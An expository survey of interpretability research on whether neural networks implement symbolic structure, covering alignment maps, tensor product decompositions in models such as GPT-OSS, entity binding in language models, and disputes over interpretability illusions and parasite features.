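The largest tests used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it answers with the other person. Reversible networks reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which never learn the task, though less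 accurately after full training than before training.

An untrained model can pass because IIA is measured only on runs with a swap. Without a swap, φ and φ⁻¹ cancel out and the model gives its original wrong answer. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can map the mixed coordinates to a vector that produces the right answer. IIA can therefore be far higher than the model's accuracy.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A reversible network with eight layers had near-perfect IIA throughout training, including at the random initial weights. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached near-perfect IIA only later in training. Orthogonal maps did so only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

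When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five more training runs of that model, they found no good map for one run that had learned the task, which they attribute to poor training of the map. The bigger failure was with the algorithm that copies x₁ in the equality task, where accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. No two of 1.28 million sampled inputs shared a vector, which is evidence against the explanation that the network had merged inputs with different values of x₁. But in the third layer, the nearest vectors with the same output were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.09 for vectors with different outputs.

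The map seems to have been too weak to use such small differences. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of them right, apparently by memorising them. When trained on the full 1.28 million, it never got more than 55% of its training swaps right. Geiger and colleagues conclude from such difficulties that the maps behind the theorem are contrived and hard to find. That fits this algorithm, but Sutter and colleagues found maps that worked for most of the others.

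### From existence to generalisation

The map in the proof is a giant lookup table, much like Zadrozny's codes. Building it requires knowing every vector the network can produce and the output each one leads to, and Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting". The theorem does not show that an analyst could learn the map from limited data, or that a map fitted to some inputs would work on others. One could therefore dismiss the result for the same reason as the stone example, where the match covers only the cases already listed.

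The maps for untrained Pythia models scored 100% on sentences that were not in their training data, for which a lookup table would have no entry. Some general relationship must therefore connect an untrained model's vectors with the right answers. Most likely, the vectors preserve the order of the names, and the map learns to work out the pattern and move the vector towards the right name. During training, the maps' scores often stayed low for a long time and then suddenly jumped, which would fit a map discovering a rule. If this explanation is right, the map performs the task and the language model only supplies the information the map needs. Sutter and colleagues accept that a map may learn the task, but they leave open why the maps generalise.

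How far the maps generalise depends on the model. In the main experiments, new sentences could contain familiar names, and success on them did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the fully trained model, the reversible network was still perfect and the orthogonal map did reasonably well.

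Generalisation can't settle every case. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the equality task that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from the inputs. It outputs D₂ without using D₁, and it never computes B₂, whether the second pair matches. Yet one can recover B₂, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. The map from (D₁, D₂) to (B₁, B₂) is invertible, works for every input and gives the correct output after every swap. In the earlier example, the base has D₁ true and D₂ false, so B₁ is true and B₂ is false. Replacing B₁ with the source's "false" makes B₁ and B₂ equal, so the inverse map sets D₂ to true and the circuit correctly outputs "yes".

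This map is neither contrived nor overfitted, but many people would deny that the circuit compares the second pair. A linear map would fail here because D₁ and D₂ encode the two comparisons much as the mixed code encodes two letters. Changing B₁ moves D₂ in opposite directions depending on the value of B₂.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, since the map gives perfect control over the circuit in the algorithm's terms. They add that an implementation may explain little, and that a good explanation should predict what the system does with new kinds of input. They thus concede the main claim of the decoder-relative view, at least for implementation, and the remaining dispute is over which maps explain the system's behavior.

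This leaves analysts with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. Analysts who allow only linear maps assume that the network encodes its variables linearly, which is part of what they set out to test. Even linear maps can fit spurious features, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* (2026). But if analysts allow any map, success is uninformative. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because the maps' scores rose with the model's own ability, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

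## Whether trained networks bind fillers to roles

The alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem can match a network with almost any algorithm. A tensor product formula is much more constrained, because once an analyst has chosen the roles, each filler-role pair must add the same vector wherever it occurs. Nothing in the design of an ordinary network makes its representations follow this rule. Since 2018, Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen, Paul Smolensky and others have been testing how closely trained networks follow it.

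### Copying digits and encoding sentences

In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to copy strings of up to six digits. In each network, an encoder compressed the string into a vector of 60 numbers, and a decoder reproduced the string from that vector. To analyse these vectors, they built a tensor product decomposition network, which has an adjustable vector for every digit and every role, plus the matrix W. They trained its output to match the encoder's vectors as closely as possible. They then replaced the encoder with this network, left the decoder unchanged, and counted how often the decoder reproduced the whole string correctly.

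W was necessary for a good fit. For a network that reversed strings, the best fit with W got 99% of the strings right, while no fit without it got more than 0.1%.

The analyst has to decide beforehand which role each digit has. McCoy and colleagues tried six role schemes, five of which they used again in 2026. Applied to the string QMZC, those five give these roles:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
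|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | before M | between Q and Z | between M and C | after Z |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present |

The sixth scheme uses positions in a tree, and the bag of words ignores order. For networks that read and write from left to right, the best scheme depended on the training task. The table gives the share of correct strings, averaged over five training runs.

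| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87.1% | 11.2% | 99.2% | 27.9% | 0.1% |
| Reverse | 6.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 17.7% | 0.2% |
| Interleave (take digits from alternate ends) | 26.9% | 18.1% | 99.2% | 62.8% | 0.3% |
| Sort | 89.5% | 89.5% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

A network that sorts digits does not need their original order, and a bag-of-words scheme, which ignores order, describes its vectors almost as well as any other scheme.

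The method worked poorly on a copying network whose encoder and decoder were both bidirectional. The best role scheme got only 18% of the strings right, though the network itself was only 83% accurate at copying. The network may have used roles that nobody tried or a non-linear code like those in some recurrent networks, or it may never have learned a reliable code.

When McCoy and colleagues combined encoders and decoders of different types, the decoder affected the networks' roles more than the encoder did. The researchers had expected each network's roles to parallel its architecture. With a left-to-right encoder and a decoder that builds its output as a tree, tree positions got 88% of the strings right, and no other role scheme got more than 11%. With a tree-based encoder and a left-to-right decoder, bidirectional roles did best, at 87%, and tree positions got 53%. So in these networks,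 the decoder causally shapes the structure of the code during training.

The same method gave much weaker results for four sentence encoders of the time. InferSent and SPINN were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), Skip-thought was trained to predict neighbouring sentences, and a Stanford model was trained to rate the sentiment of film reviews. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the encoders' real vectors for four tasks and checked how often the classifiers gave the same answer for the fitted vectors. On three of the tasks, structured roles had no clear advantage over a bag of words. On the entailment task, tree positions raised agreement from 58% to 76% for SPINN and from 49% to 67% for the sentiment model. InferSent improved only from 71% to 77%, and no scheme got above 37% for Skip-thought.

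Analogy tests revealed a little more structure. For example, "I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know" should hold if roles are numbered from the left but not if they are numbered from the right. In these tests, three of the four models came closest to bidirectional roles. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the encoders stored a bag of words plus incomplete information about order. As with the sorting networks, the training tasks may explain this, since another model had scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another while ignoring word order.

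### Learning the roles

A poor fit may mean only that the analyst chose the wrong roles. In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) therefore trained a second network, ROLE, to learn the roles. ROLE reads the whole input and gives each word a weighted mixture of up to 50 role vectors, and its training favors a single role per word.

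Soulos and colleagues applied ROLE to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed to test compositional generalisation. In SCAN, "jump opposite left" means to turn left twice and then jump. The network got 98.5% of ordinary test commands right. The fitted vectors led to the right output at most 44% of the time with hand-made roles, and 94.8% of the time with the roles ROLE found. When the researchers gave each word only its strongest role and fitted the formula again, the figure was still 92.4%.

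Because ROLE uses the context of every word, it might compute some of the structure itself, much like a powerful alignment map. It could even give every word in every command its own role, which would take up to 151,688 rules to describe and would explain nothing. But ROLE used only 16 of its 50 roles, and Soulos and colleagues wrote 47 rules that exactly predict the roles it assigns for 98.7% of commands, including commands it was not trained on. For instance, one role belongs only to the word "and", and another marks the last word before "after". The last word is informative because "twice" and "thrice" can occur only there.

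Soulos and colleagues also made the first edits to single constituents. They took the network's vector for "jump opposite left", subtracted the fitted vector for "opposite" in its role, and added the one for "around" in the role that the rules assign to it. The decoder then alternated between turning and jumping, which is the correct output for "jump around left". If a new word changed the roles of other words, they updated those too. The output usually remained correct even after five successive edits, so the decoder was responding to the individual parts that the formula identifies. For the four sentence encoders, however, they still found little evidence of compositional structure using ROLE.

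### Replacing the encoder with a formula

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues extended this method of rebuilding vectors from their parts to more kinds of network, including large language models, under the name DISCOVER. Lee and colleagues' Othello probe does the reverse, reading squares and colours out of the vectors.

McCoy and colleagues trained small networks to copy, reverse or interleave strings of up to six letters. They used a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network, a Transformer, and a variant they call a bottleneck Transformer. An ordinary Transformer is an easy case because it has one vector per letter, and each vector may need to hold only its own letter and position. In the bottleneck version, the decoder sees only the first vector, so that vector has to hold the whole string. Four architectures and three tasks, with ten training runs of each combination and five role schemes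 fitted to each run, gave 600 fits.

Bidirectional roles worked for every combination of architecture and task. Average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations, and 97.3% for the bottleneck Transformer that reversed strings. The other schemes often failed, which matters because a formula that fitted everything would be uninformative. The bag of words always failed, and neither one-directional scheme worked for most of the interleaving networks.

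The number of roles doesn't explain these differences. Counting from the left and counting from the right both use six roles, yet their accuracies often differed greatly. The neighbour scheme has 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme only 21, but the neighbour scheme did worse every time. It can't distinguish a few strings, such as AAABAA and AABAAA, because their filler-role pairs are the same, but such strings are too rare to explain most of its errors.

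### Periods in seven language models

A language model has a vector for every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) at every layer, so the choice of which vector to analyse is less obvious. McCoy and colleagues chose the period. In these models, a token's vector can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the period is the first token whose vector can draw on the whole sentence.

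To find out what the period's vector contains, they trained a separate six-layer Transformer, the reader, to reproduce the preceding words from it. They used lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and complex sentences, such as those with relative clauses or passives. The reader exactly reproduced every simple sentence, usually more than 85% of the lists, and usually more than half of the complex sentences.

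They then gave the reader fitted vectors in place of the real ones. With roles for subject, verb and object, the reader again reproduced every simple sentence. For lists, fitted vectors with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the real vectors. Using the preceding word as the role worked much worse, although this scheme had 301 roles instead of 12 and always contained enough information to reconstruct the order, since no word occurred twice in a list.

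More surprisingly, on the complex sentences, bidirectional roles clearly beat roles based on grammar, such as "adjective modifying the object". This might have been because the reader's task was to write out the words in order, so McCoy and colleagues trained new readers to output a grammatical analysis of the sentence instead, but bidirectional roles still did best. Periods therefore seem to store mainly the order of the words, from which a reader can derive the grammar.

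These results show what structure a newly trained reader can use, but the language model itself may never use that structure. The next experiment therefore had the language model read the fitted vectors.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks that need structure:

- solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- drawing conclusions from syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
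- turning active sentences into passive ones
- changing the past tense to the present
- turning statements into questions

The programs define two functions and two lists and then apply one function to one list, so the model must keep track of which value belongs to which name. Other studies of how language models bind entities to their properties have the same requirement. GPT-OSS got 76% of the syllogisms and 94% of the passives right, and scored more than 96% on each of the other tasks.

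They fitted a formula for each of the model's 25 layers and used its output to replace the vectors of every token that varied between prompts. Only the fixed instructions and examples kept their original vectors. The model then had to produce its answer from the fitted vectors.

The study compared a bag of words with four other role schemes. Two of these assume that each token's vector holds only that token, and two assume that it also holds every earlier token. In each pair, one scheme uses bidirectional positions and the other uses task-specific positions, such as "second letter of the list x". When a vector holds earlier tokens, the task-specific role records both the earlier token's position and the position of the token whose vector holds it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as represented at the object noun".

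The task-specific scheme that includes earlier tokens did best on all six tasks. Its accuracy was within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own, with the largest gap in arithmetic. On the language tasks, bidirectional roles that included earlier tokens did almost as well.

For arithmetic, the fitted vectors are unlikely to contain the answers already. In the formula, a number in a given role adds the same vector whatever the other numbers are, so a linear decoder could not read a × b + c from the sum. GPT-OSS probably still does at least part of the calculation at the tokens it generates after the replaced part of the prompt.

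### Editing one constituent

Replacing every vector does not show whether the network responds to the individual parts, so McCoy and colleagues tested this with the same kind of edit as in the SCAN experiments. To change the last letter of QMZ to U, they took the network's real vector, subtracted the formula's contribution for Z in third position, and added its contribution for U. Such edits change every number in the vector, so the test does not depend on any single entry standing for a letter. The edits worked almost perfectly in the small networks. In the periods of the seven language models, they worked nearly as well as the reader's own accuracy allowed.

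In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the average accuracy was 0.903. Some edits replaced a filler. For example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type succeeded 97.8% of the time. Others kept the filler and changed its role:

| Change of role | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Swapping two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 0.978 |
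| Moving a letter from one Python list to the other | 0.950 |
| Moving an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Moving a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 0.892 |
| Moving a relative clause from the object to the subject | 0.958 |

Moving a relative clause can also require changing a verb in the answer from singular to plural, so success involves more than reordering the same words. Unlike the original Transformer, GPT-OSS doesn't add position vectors to its input, so these edits can't work by adjusting a built-in position code.

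Under the best-fitting role scheme, a word leaves a trace in the vector of every later token, so changing "spy" to "astronaut" means editing all the vectors from "spy" onwards. McCoy and colleagues also tried editing only the word's own vectors. This usually worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but accuracy fell substantially when the edit changed a word's role. GPT-OSS thus seems to get a word's identity mainly from that word's own vectors, while information about structure is spread over many tokens. The fitted formula doesn't show this difference, because it includes traces of every earlier word whether or not the model uses them.

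A further test asked whether the edits changed grammatical roles or only positions in the word order. Consider moving "popular" in these two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian → The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian → The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian

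In both cases, "popular" moves from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. If only word order mattered, the edit computed for one sentence should also work on the other. McCoy and colleagues tested eight such pairs of changes. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were computed for. Of the 16 mismatched combinations, 12 succeeded at most 7% of the time, and the other four, all involving relative clauses, succeeded 38% to 61% of the time. The edits therefore depend mainly on grammar, but in sentences with relative clauses the model may use a mixture of grammatical and linear roles.

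### Pairs that the formula has never seen

None of these results rules out the possibility that a network uses a separate, unrelated vector for each filler-role pair. McCoy and colleagues showed this with an encoder that gave every letter in every position its own random vector. The formula still fitted the encoder's representations well.

The test on withheld pairs can distinguish the two accounts, because the formula can predict an unseen pair only if the network reuses its filler and role vectors. For the letter strings, the data used to fit the formula excluded A in first position, B in second, and so on up to F in sixth, counting from either the left or the right. The networks had been trained on all of these pairs.

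Even if the network's letter-position pairs were unrelated, guessing would sometimes succeed. Suppose a copying network receives AMCDQW, and the formula was fitted without A, C or D in these positions. At best, the pairs used in fitting determine where M, Q and W go, which leaves three letters for three places. These can be arranged in six ways, so a guess is right one time in six. With n unseen pairs, the chance is 1/n!, or 1 in 120 for five. This baseline is demanding because it assumes that the missing letters are already known.

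For the letter strings, every combination of architecture and task except the interleaving Transformer did well above this baseline when several pairs were unseen, although some results varied a lot between training runs. The representations of periods in all seven language models also passed, except in the first layer in some cases, as did GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

The success depends partly on how one fits the formula. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the filler and role vectors to use fewer dimensions, which forces pairs to share more. They chose its strength using one set of withheld pairs and ran the final test on another. On the first set, which had five pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 0% to between 86% and 90% for the periods of three language models. Without it, the formula had apparently learned each pair separately. The penalty can't create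 sharing that is absent from the network, since the formula still failed completely on the encoder with random vectors. But the same vectors can look systematic or unsystematic depending on the settings of the analysis.

For arithmetic, the penalty raised accuracy with two unseen pairs only from 8% to 43%, which is below the 50% that guessing could reach. Ten digits may be too few examples to fit a formula for how a digit's vector carries over to a new position. Or GPT-OSS may represent a number differently for multiplication than for addition. The failure of the interleaving Transformer is also hard to interpret, because its fits were perfect on the two unseen pairs used to set the penalty, B in second position and E in fifth. The network may share letter vectors across some positions but not others.

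### What a good fit leaves open

McCoy and colleagues supplied the roles in all the 2026 experiments because they wanted to study how networks represent structure in domains where the relevant structure is already clear. The result therefore depends on their knowledge of the task. Some of their roles also include a good deal of context. In arithmetic, a digit's role includes whether the digit is negative and which operators have come before it. The formula requires a fixed contribution only within each role, so including more context in the roles makes a good fit easier to achieve. The test on withheld pairs reduces this concern for most tasks, but not for arithmetic, the only task that failed it.

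A good fit also doesn't identify the network's own roles, since a richer scheme can fit representations built with a simpler one. Bidirectional roles fit the reversing recurrent networks almost perfectly, but right-to-left roles do nearly as well, so those networks may make little use of position from the left. McCoy and colleagues used the same roles for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, and the good fit doesn't mean that every layer stores the same information. One could remove distinctions from a successful scheme until it no longer fits. They left this for later work because they claim only that some tensor product representation fits. The withheld-pair test doesn't identify the roles either. For the language models, it used fixed sentence patterns in which, for instance, the second word was always the subject, so grammatical and linear roles coincided.

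A third difficulty with the evidence for limitivism is that the reader reconstructed 96% of complex sentences from the fitted vectors for GPT-OSS's periods and only 71% from the real ones. McCoy and colleagues attribute this gap to noise in the real vectors.

However, the formula has an advantage over the reader because it receives the sentence itself as input, so its vectors can encode words that the real vectors have lost. Suppose an adjective shifts the period's vector by a full step in half of all sentences and not at all in the other half. A reader of the real vectors will miss the adjective half the time. The fitted formula learns the average effect and shifts the vector by half a step in every sentence, which the reader may detect every time.

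A limitivist could call such losses noise, but GPT-OSS might instead drop an adjective whenever the adjective has little bearing on what comes next. That would be a regular part of how the model works, not a flaw in its symbols. One could test this by checking whether a sentence's content predicts which words the reader gets wrong. The same caution applies to the 0.903 average for edits, which McCoy and colleagues also count in favour of limitivism. An edit can fail because the network is only approximately symbolic or because the analyst's roles are slightly wrong.

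### Why compositional vectors may not generalise

Networks that combine shared fillers and roles should handle new combinations easily, but many experiments have found that trained networks don't. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. The networks often made errors when a word such as "hedgehog" appeared as an object after occurring only as a subject during training.

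These findings don't contradict the test on withheld pairs, because the network had trained on those pairs and only the formula had not been fitted to them. A network may learn compositional vectors for the combinations it trains on and nothing useful for the rest. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word2vec, an early model that stores one vector for each word in a table. If its vectors satisfy king − man + woman ≈ queen, training produced that pattern, and nothing in the table enforces it. If "queen" had never occurred in the training text, its vector would be arbitrary, even though the vectors for the other three words would still predict what it should be. Most networks compute their vectors instead of looking them up, and it is an open question whether the explanation applies to them.

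Rare roles can cause errors, just as rare words can. The online demonstration by McCoy and colleagues includes a network that copies over 99% of test strings correctly but fails on most single-digit strings. Under a bidirectional scheme, the digit in such a string is both first and last. This role hardly ever occurs in training because there are only ten such strings, though each digit appears many times in other roles.

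Networks trained on SCAN often fail on commands unlike those in their training data. Soulos and colleagues suggest another reason for this, based on the roles that ROLE found. The 47 rules that assign these roles are compositional but convoluted. For example, the first word after "after" gets one role if the command ends in "thrice" and contains a rotation word ("opposite" or "around"), and usually a different one otherwise. A network with such specific roles might have no suitable role for a word in an unfamiliar kind of command. If so, networks with simpler roles should generalise better, and ROLE could be used to test this.

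The failure could also lie in the decoder. Vegner and colleagues point out that a later component may be unable to use a well-structured representation. One could locate the problem by withholding a combination from the network's own training and then building its vector from the fitted filler and role. If the network's decoder gives the right output for that vector, the problem is that the encoder did not produce it. If the decoder gives the wrong output, a better-structured vector would not have been enough.

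## Whether networks use the structure that a decoder finds

Suppose a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. An earlier layer might encode some other property of the request that affects both the activations and the refusal. The probe would then be accurate even if nothing later in the network depended on the information it decodes.

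An intervention can rule this out, but only for the change the researchers made and the prompts they tried. It doesn't show that the model's ordinary refusals arise the same way, because an intervention can work through a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

### Keeping track of who lives where

The best evidence that language models use a structure that analysts have decoded comes from short texts about several people, for example one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to know which country goes with which person, and only the text can tell it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a label, which they call a binding ID, to the vector for each name and each country. A name and a country that belong together get matching labels.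 For country a in pair number k, the vector is

f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the label. Names have sums of the same form, with label vectors of their own. Addition is enough here, even though John + subject + Mary + object is ambiguous, because each word's sum sits in that word's own vector.

Because nobody can observe a label separately from its word, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two labels. They averaged the vectors of countries in the second pair and subtracted the average for countries in the first pair, which cancelled out the countries themselves. Adding this difference to the vector for France and subtracting it from the vector for Thailand should swap the two countries' labels, so the model should place Alice in Bangkok. The table shows the share of answers from the language model LLaMA 30B that still matched the original text.

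| Labels exchanged | Asked about first person | Asked about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries' | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names' | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The score compares only the two countries in the text, so a model that the edit had merely damaged would be right about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, as expected. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

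The labels also carry over between tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the labels in the capitals task with labels estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 71% with labels from a task about coloured shapes and 47% with labels from short biographies, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random vectors. The edits worked better in larger models. However, one question-answering task used a different mechanism.

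Feng and Steinhardt also altered the model's position codes so that the two names, or the two countries, swapped positions. The answers hardly changed, so the label doesn't depend on a word's position, though it could still record the order in which the pairs appeared. Several later studies concluded that models find the answer by whether its clause comes first, second, and so on, but the evidence was strong only for lists of two or three items.

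Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this idea on lists of up to 20 clauses, with an interchange intervention on the vector at the prompt's last token. They designed the two prompts so that each hypothesis about the vector's contents predicts a different answer. Here is a short version:

| Prompt | Pairs, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
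| Source | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

If the vector holds the clause number, two, copying it from the source to the base should change the answer from "tea" to "jam". If it holds the name in the question, Ann, the answer should change to "ale". If it holds a pointer to the word "pie", the answer should change to "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

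The models used all three mechanisms. In Gemma 2 2B, with 20 clauses, the clause number almost entirely determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The other two mechanisms mattered more there, and their shares depended on the answer's position within its clause. When the answer came first in its clause, the model relied on the pointer. A word's vector can't draw on later words, so the vector for "Tim" in "Tim loves tea" can't record that Tim goes with tea, and the lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?"

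A simpler explanation for the answer "pie" is that the copied vector already contains it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a source prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the base prompt, so a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the vector from the same layer as before, but it did when they copied the vector from the next layer. So the vector held a pointer at the earlier layer and the answer itself at the next.

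A formula that combines the three mechanisms predicted the probabilities of Gemma's answers with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. A rule that always picks the clause indicated by the clause number scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all clauses as equally likely. Much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from assuming that the clause number is exact, since a version with only a blurred clause number, which also favours neighbouring clauses, scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same general pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

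The earlier experiments showed that the models use something like a label. But several mechanisms can produce the same results on a list of two items, so an intervention that worked almost perfectly on such lists didn't show how the models handle longer ones.

### A variable that the intervention creates

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a worse problem, in which an intervention succeeds although the activations it changes normally play no part in the behaviour. A version of their example needs only two numbers. Let x be 1 or −1. A network outputs x by way of a path that bypasses one of its layers. The layer itself holds the vector (x, 0), and the network adds twice the second coordinate to its output:

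output = x + 2 × (second coordinate)

The layer contributes nothing to the output, because its first coordinate is disconnected (it tracks x but affects nothing) and its second is dormant (it would affect the output but is always 0).

Suppose a base run has x = −1 and a source run has x = 1, so the layer's vectors are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Copying either coordinate or both from the source leaves the output at −1. Copying only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) changes the output. That component is (−½, −½) in the base and (½, ½) in the source, so the copy adds (1, 1) to the base vector and gives (0, 1). The runs differ only in the disconnected coordinate, but the copy uses that difference to change the dormant coordinate from 0 to 1. The output becomes −1 + 2 = 1, as if x had changed.

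Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Earlier research had traced how it does this. In layers 7 and 8, some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. Layer 8's feedforward block, which processes each token separately, sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute little.

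They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction in the feedforward block and one in the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output, that each carry the order of the names. They then swapped the order of the names along each direction. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

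| Location | Direction found | Same direction without its disconnected part | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

In the feedforward block, most of the direction's effect depended on activations that can't affect the output, and replacing the entire block's activations slightly helped the model. Swapping activations along the direction alone changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, though Makelov and colleagues argue that the 46.7% reduction is large for one component when several share a signal. The test used new names, places and sentence patterns, so the direction didn't merely fit the examples used to find it. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

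At least 2,304 dimensions of the block's activations are disconnected from its output, because the output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, similar directions could change the answer to "The Eiffel Tower is in" from Paris to Rome. This may explain the earlier finding that a method for editing facts in a model's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

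### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions reported in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

They argue in part that a genuine representation can overlap with directions that later layers ignore. For example, suppose a layer holds (x, x) and later layers read only the second coordinate. The diagonal direction carries x, although its first coordinate affects nothing. Showing an illusion therefore requires showing both that part of the direction is disconnected and that the rest is dormant. In this example, the second coordinate isn't dormant because it varies with x.

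A harder problem is that the word "dormant" depends on how one splits up the activations. One can write the vector in the two-number example as

(x, 0) = (x/2, x/2) + (x/2, −x/2)

The network turns these two parts into contributions of x and −x. On this description, the layer holds two active copies of x whose effects cancel, and the swap along the diagonal changes only one of them. The network's ordinary outputs fit both descriptions equally well. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but find it unlikely in practice, because it would require such a cancelling pair in almost every feedforward block between two communicating components.

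They also concede that if we add the path that bypasses the layer as a third coordinate, we can rotate the coordinates so that the diagonal carries the signal and the others form a disconnected and dormant pair. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. Calling the direction an illusion therefore assumes that a network's components are meaningful units. That assumption is reasonable for studying what the feedforward block does, but it is a choice about how to divide up the network.

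The experiments on names and countries are much less exposed to this problem, because neither involved searching for a direction that produces the desired output. Feng and Steinhardt used differences between average activations. Activations hardly differ along a dormant direction, so it can't contribute much to those vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied whole vectors. The edits to single constituents in GPT-OSS are also less exposed, because McCoy and colleagues fitted their formula to activations rather than to answers.

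### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe a problem that can occur without a strictly disconnected or dormant direction. They treat a feature as having an input side, which determines its value, and an output side, which is what it does. An alignment map can take the input side from a direction that separates the inputs by some property, and the output side from another direction that steers the output. If the two directions work independently in the network, the combination is a parasite feature.

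An alignment map can make a network appear to use information that it ignores. Suppose a language model is given an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. An alignment map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction then changes "is" to "are", as if the verb depended on the subject's gender.

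With a linear alignment map, copying one coordinate from a source vector s to a base vector h gives

new h = h + (r · (s − h)) w

The map reads the difference between the two inputs along r and writes the result along w. A general linear map can use different directions for r and w and can make the change it writes larger than the difference it reads.

Suppose the gender coordinate is between −1.1 and −0.9 for masculine subjects and between 0.9 and 1.1 for feminine ones. All the subjects are singular, so their number coordinate is −2. The verb is singular when this coordinate is below −1 and plural when it is above 1. A map that adds twice the difference in gender to the number coordinate raises it by at least 3.6 when the source is feminine and the base is masculine. The result is at least 1.6, so the verb becomes plural. Between two masculine subjects, the change is at most 0.4, and the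 verb stays singular.

Any multiplier between about 1.67 and 5 would work here. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a separating direction and a steering direction exist, the two aren't parallel, and

m / s > (M + t) / 2d

Here m is the smallest distance between any vector and the nearer steering threshold, and s is the largest difference within one class along the separating direction. M is the largest distance from zero along the steering direction, t is the threshold, and d is the distance from zero that every vector exceeds along the separating direction. In the example, the left side is 1/0.2 = 5 and the right side is 3/1.8 ≈ 1.67. The theorem requires tight, well-separated classes, but it doesn't require the network to connect gender with number.

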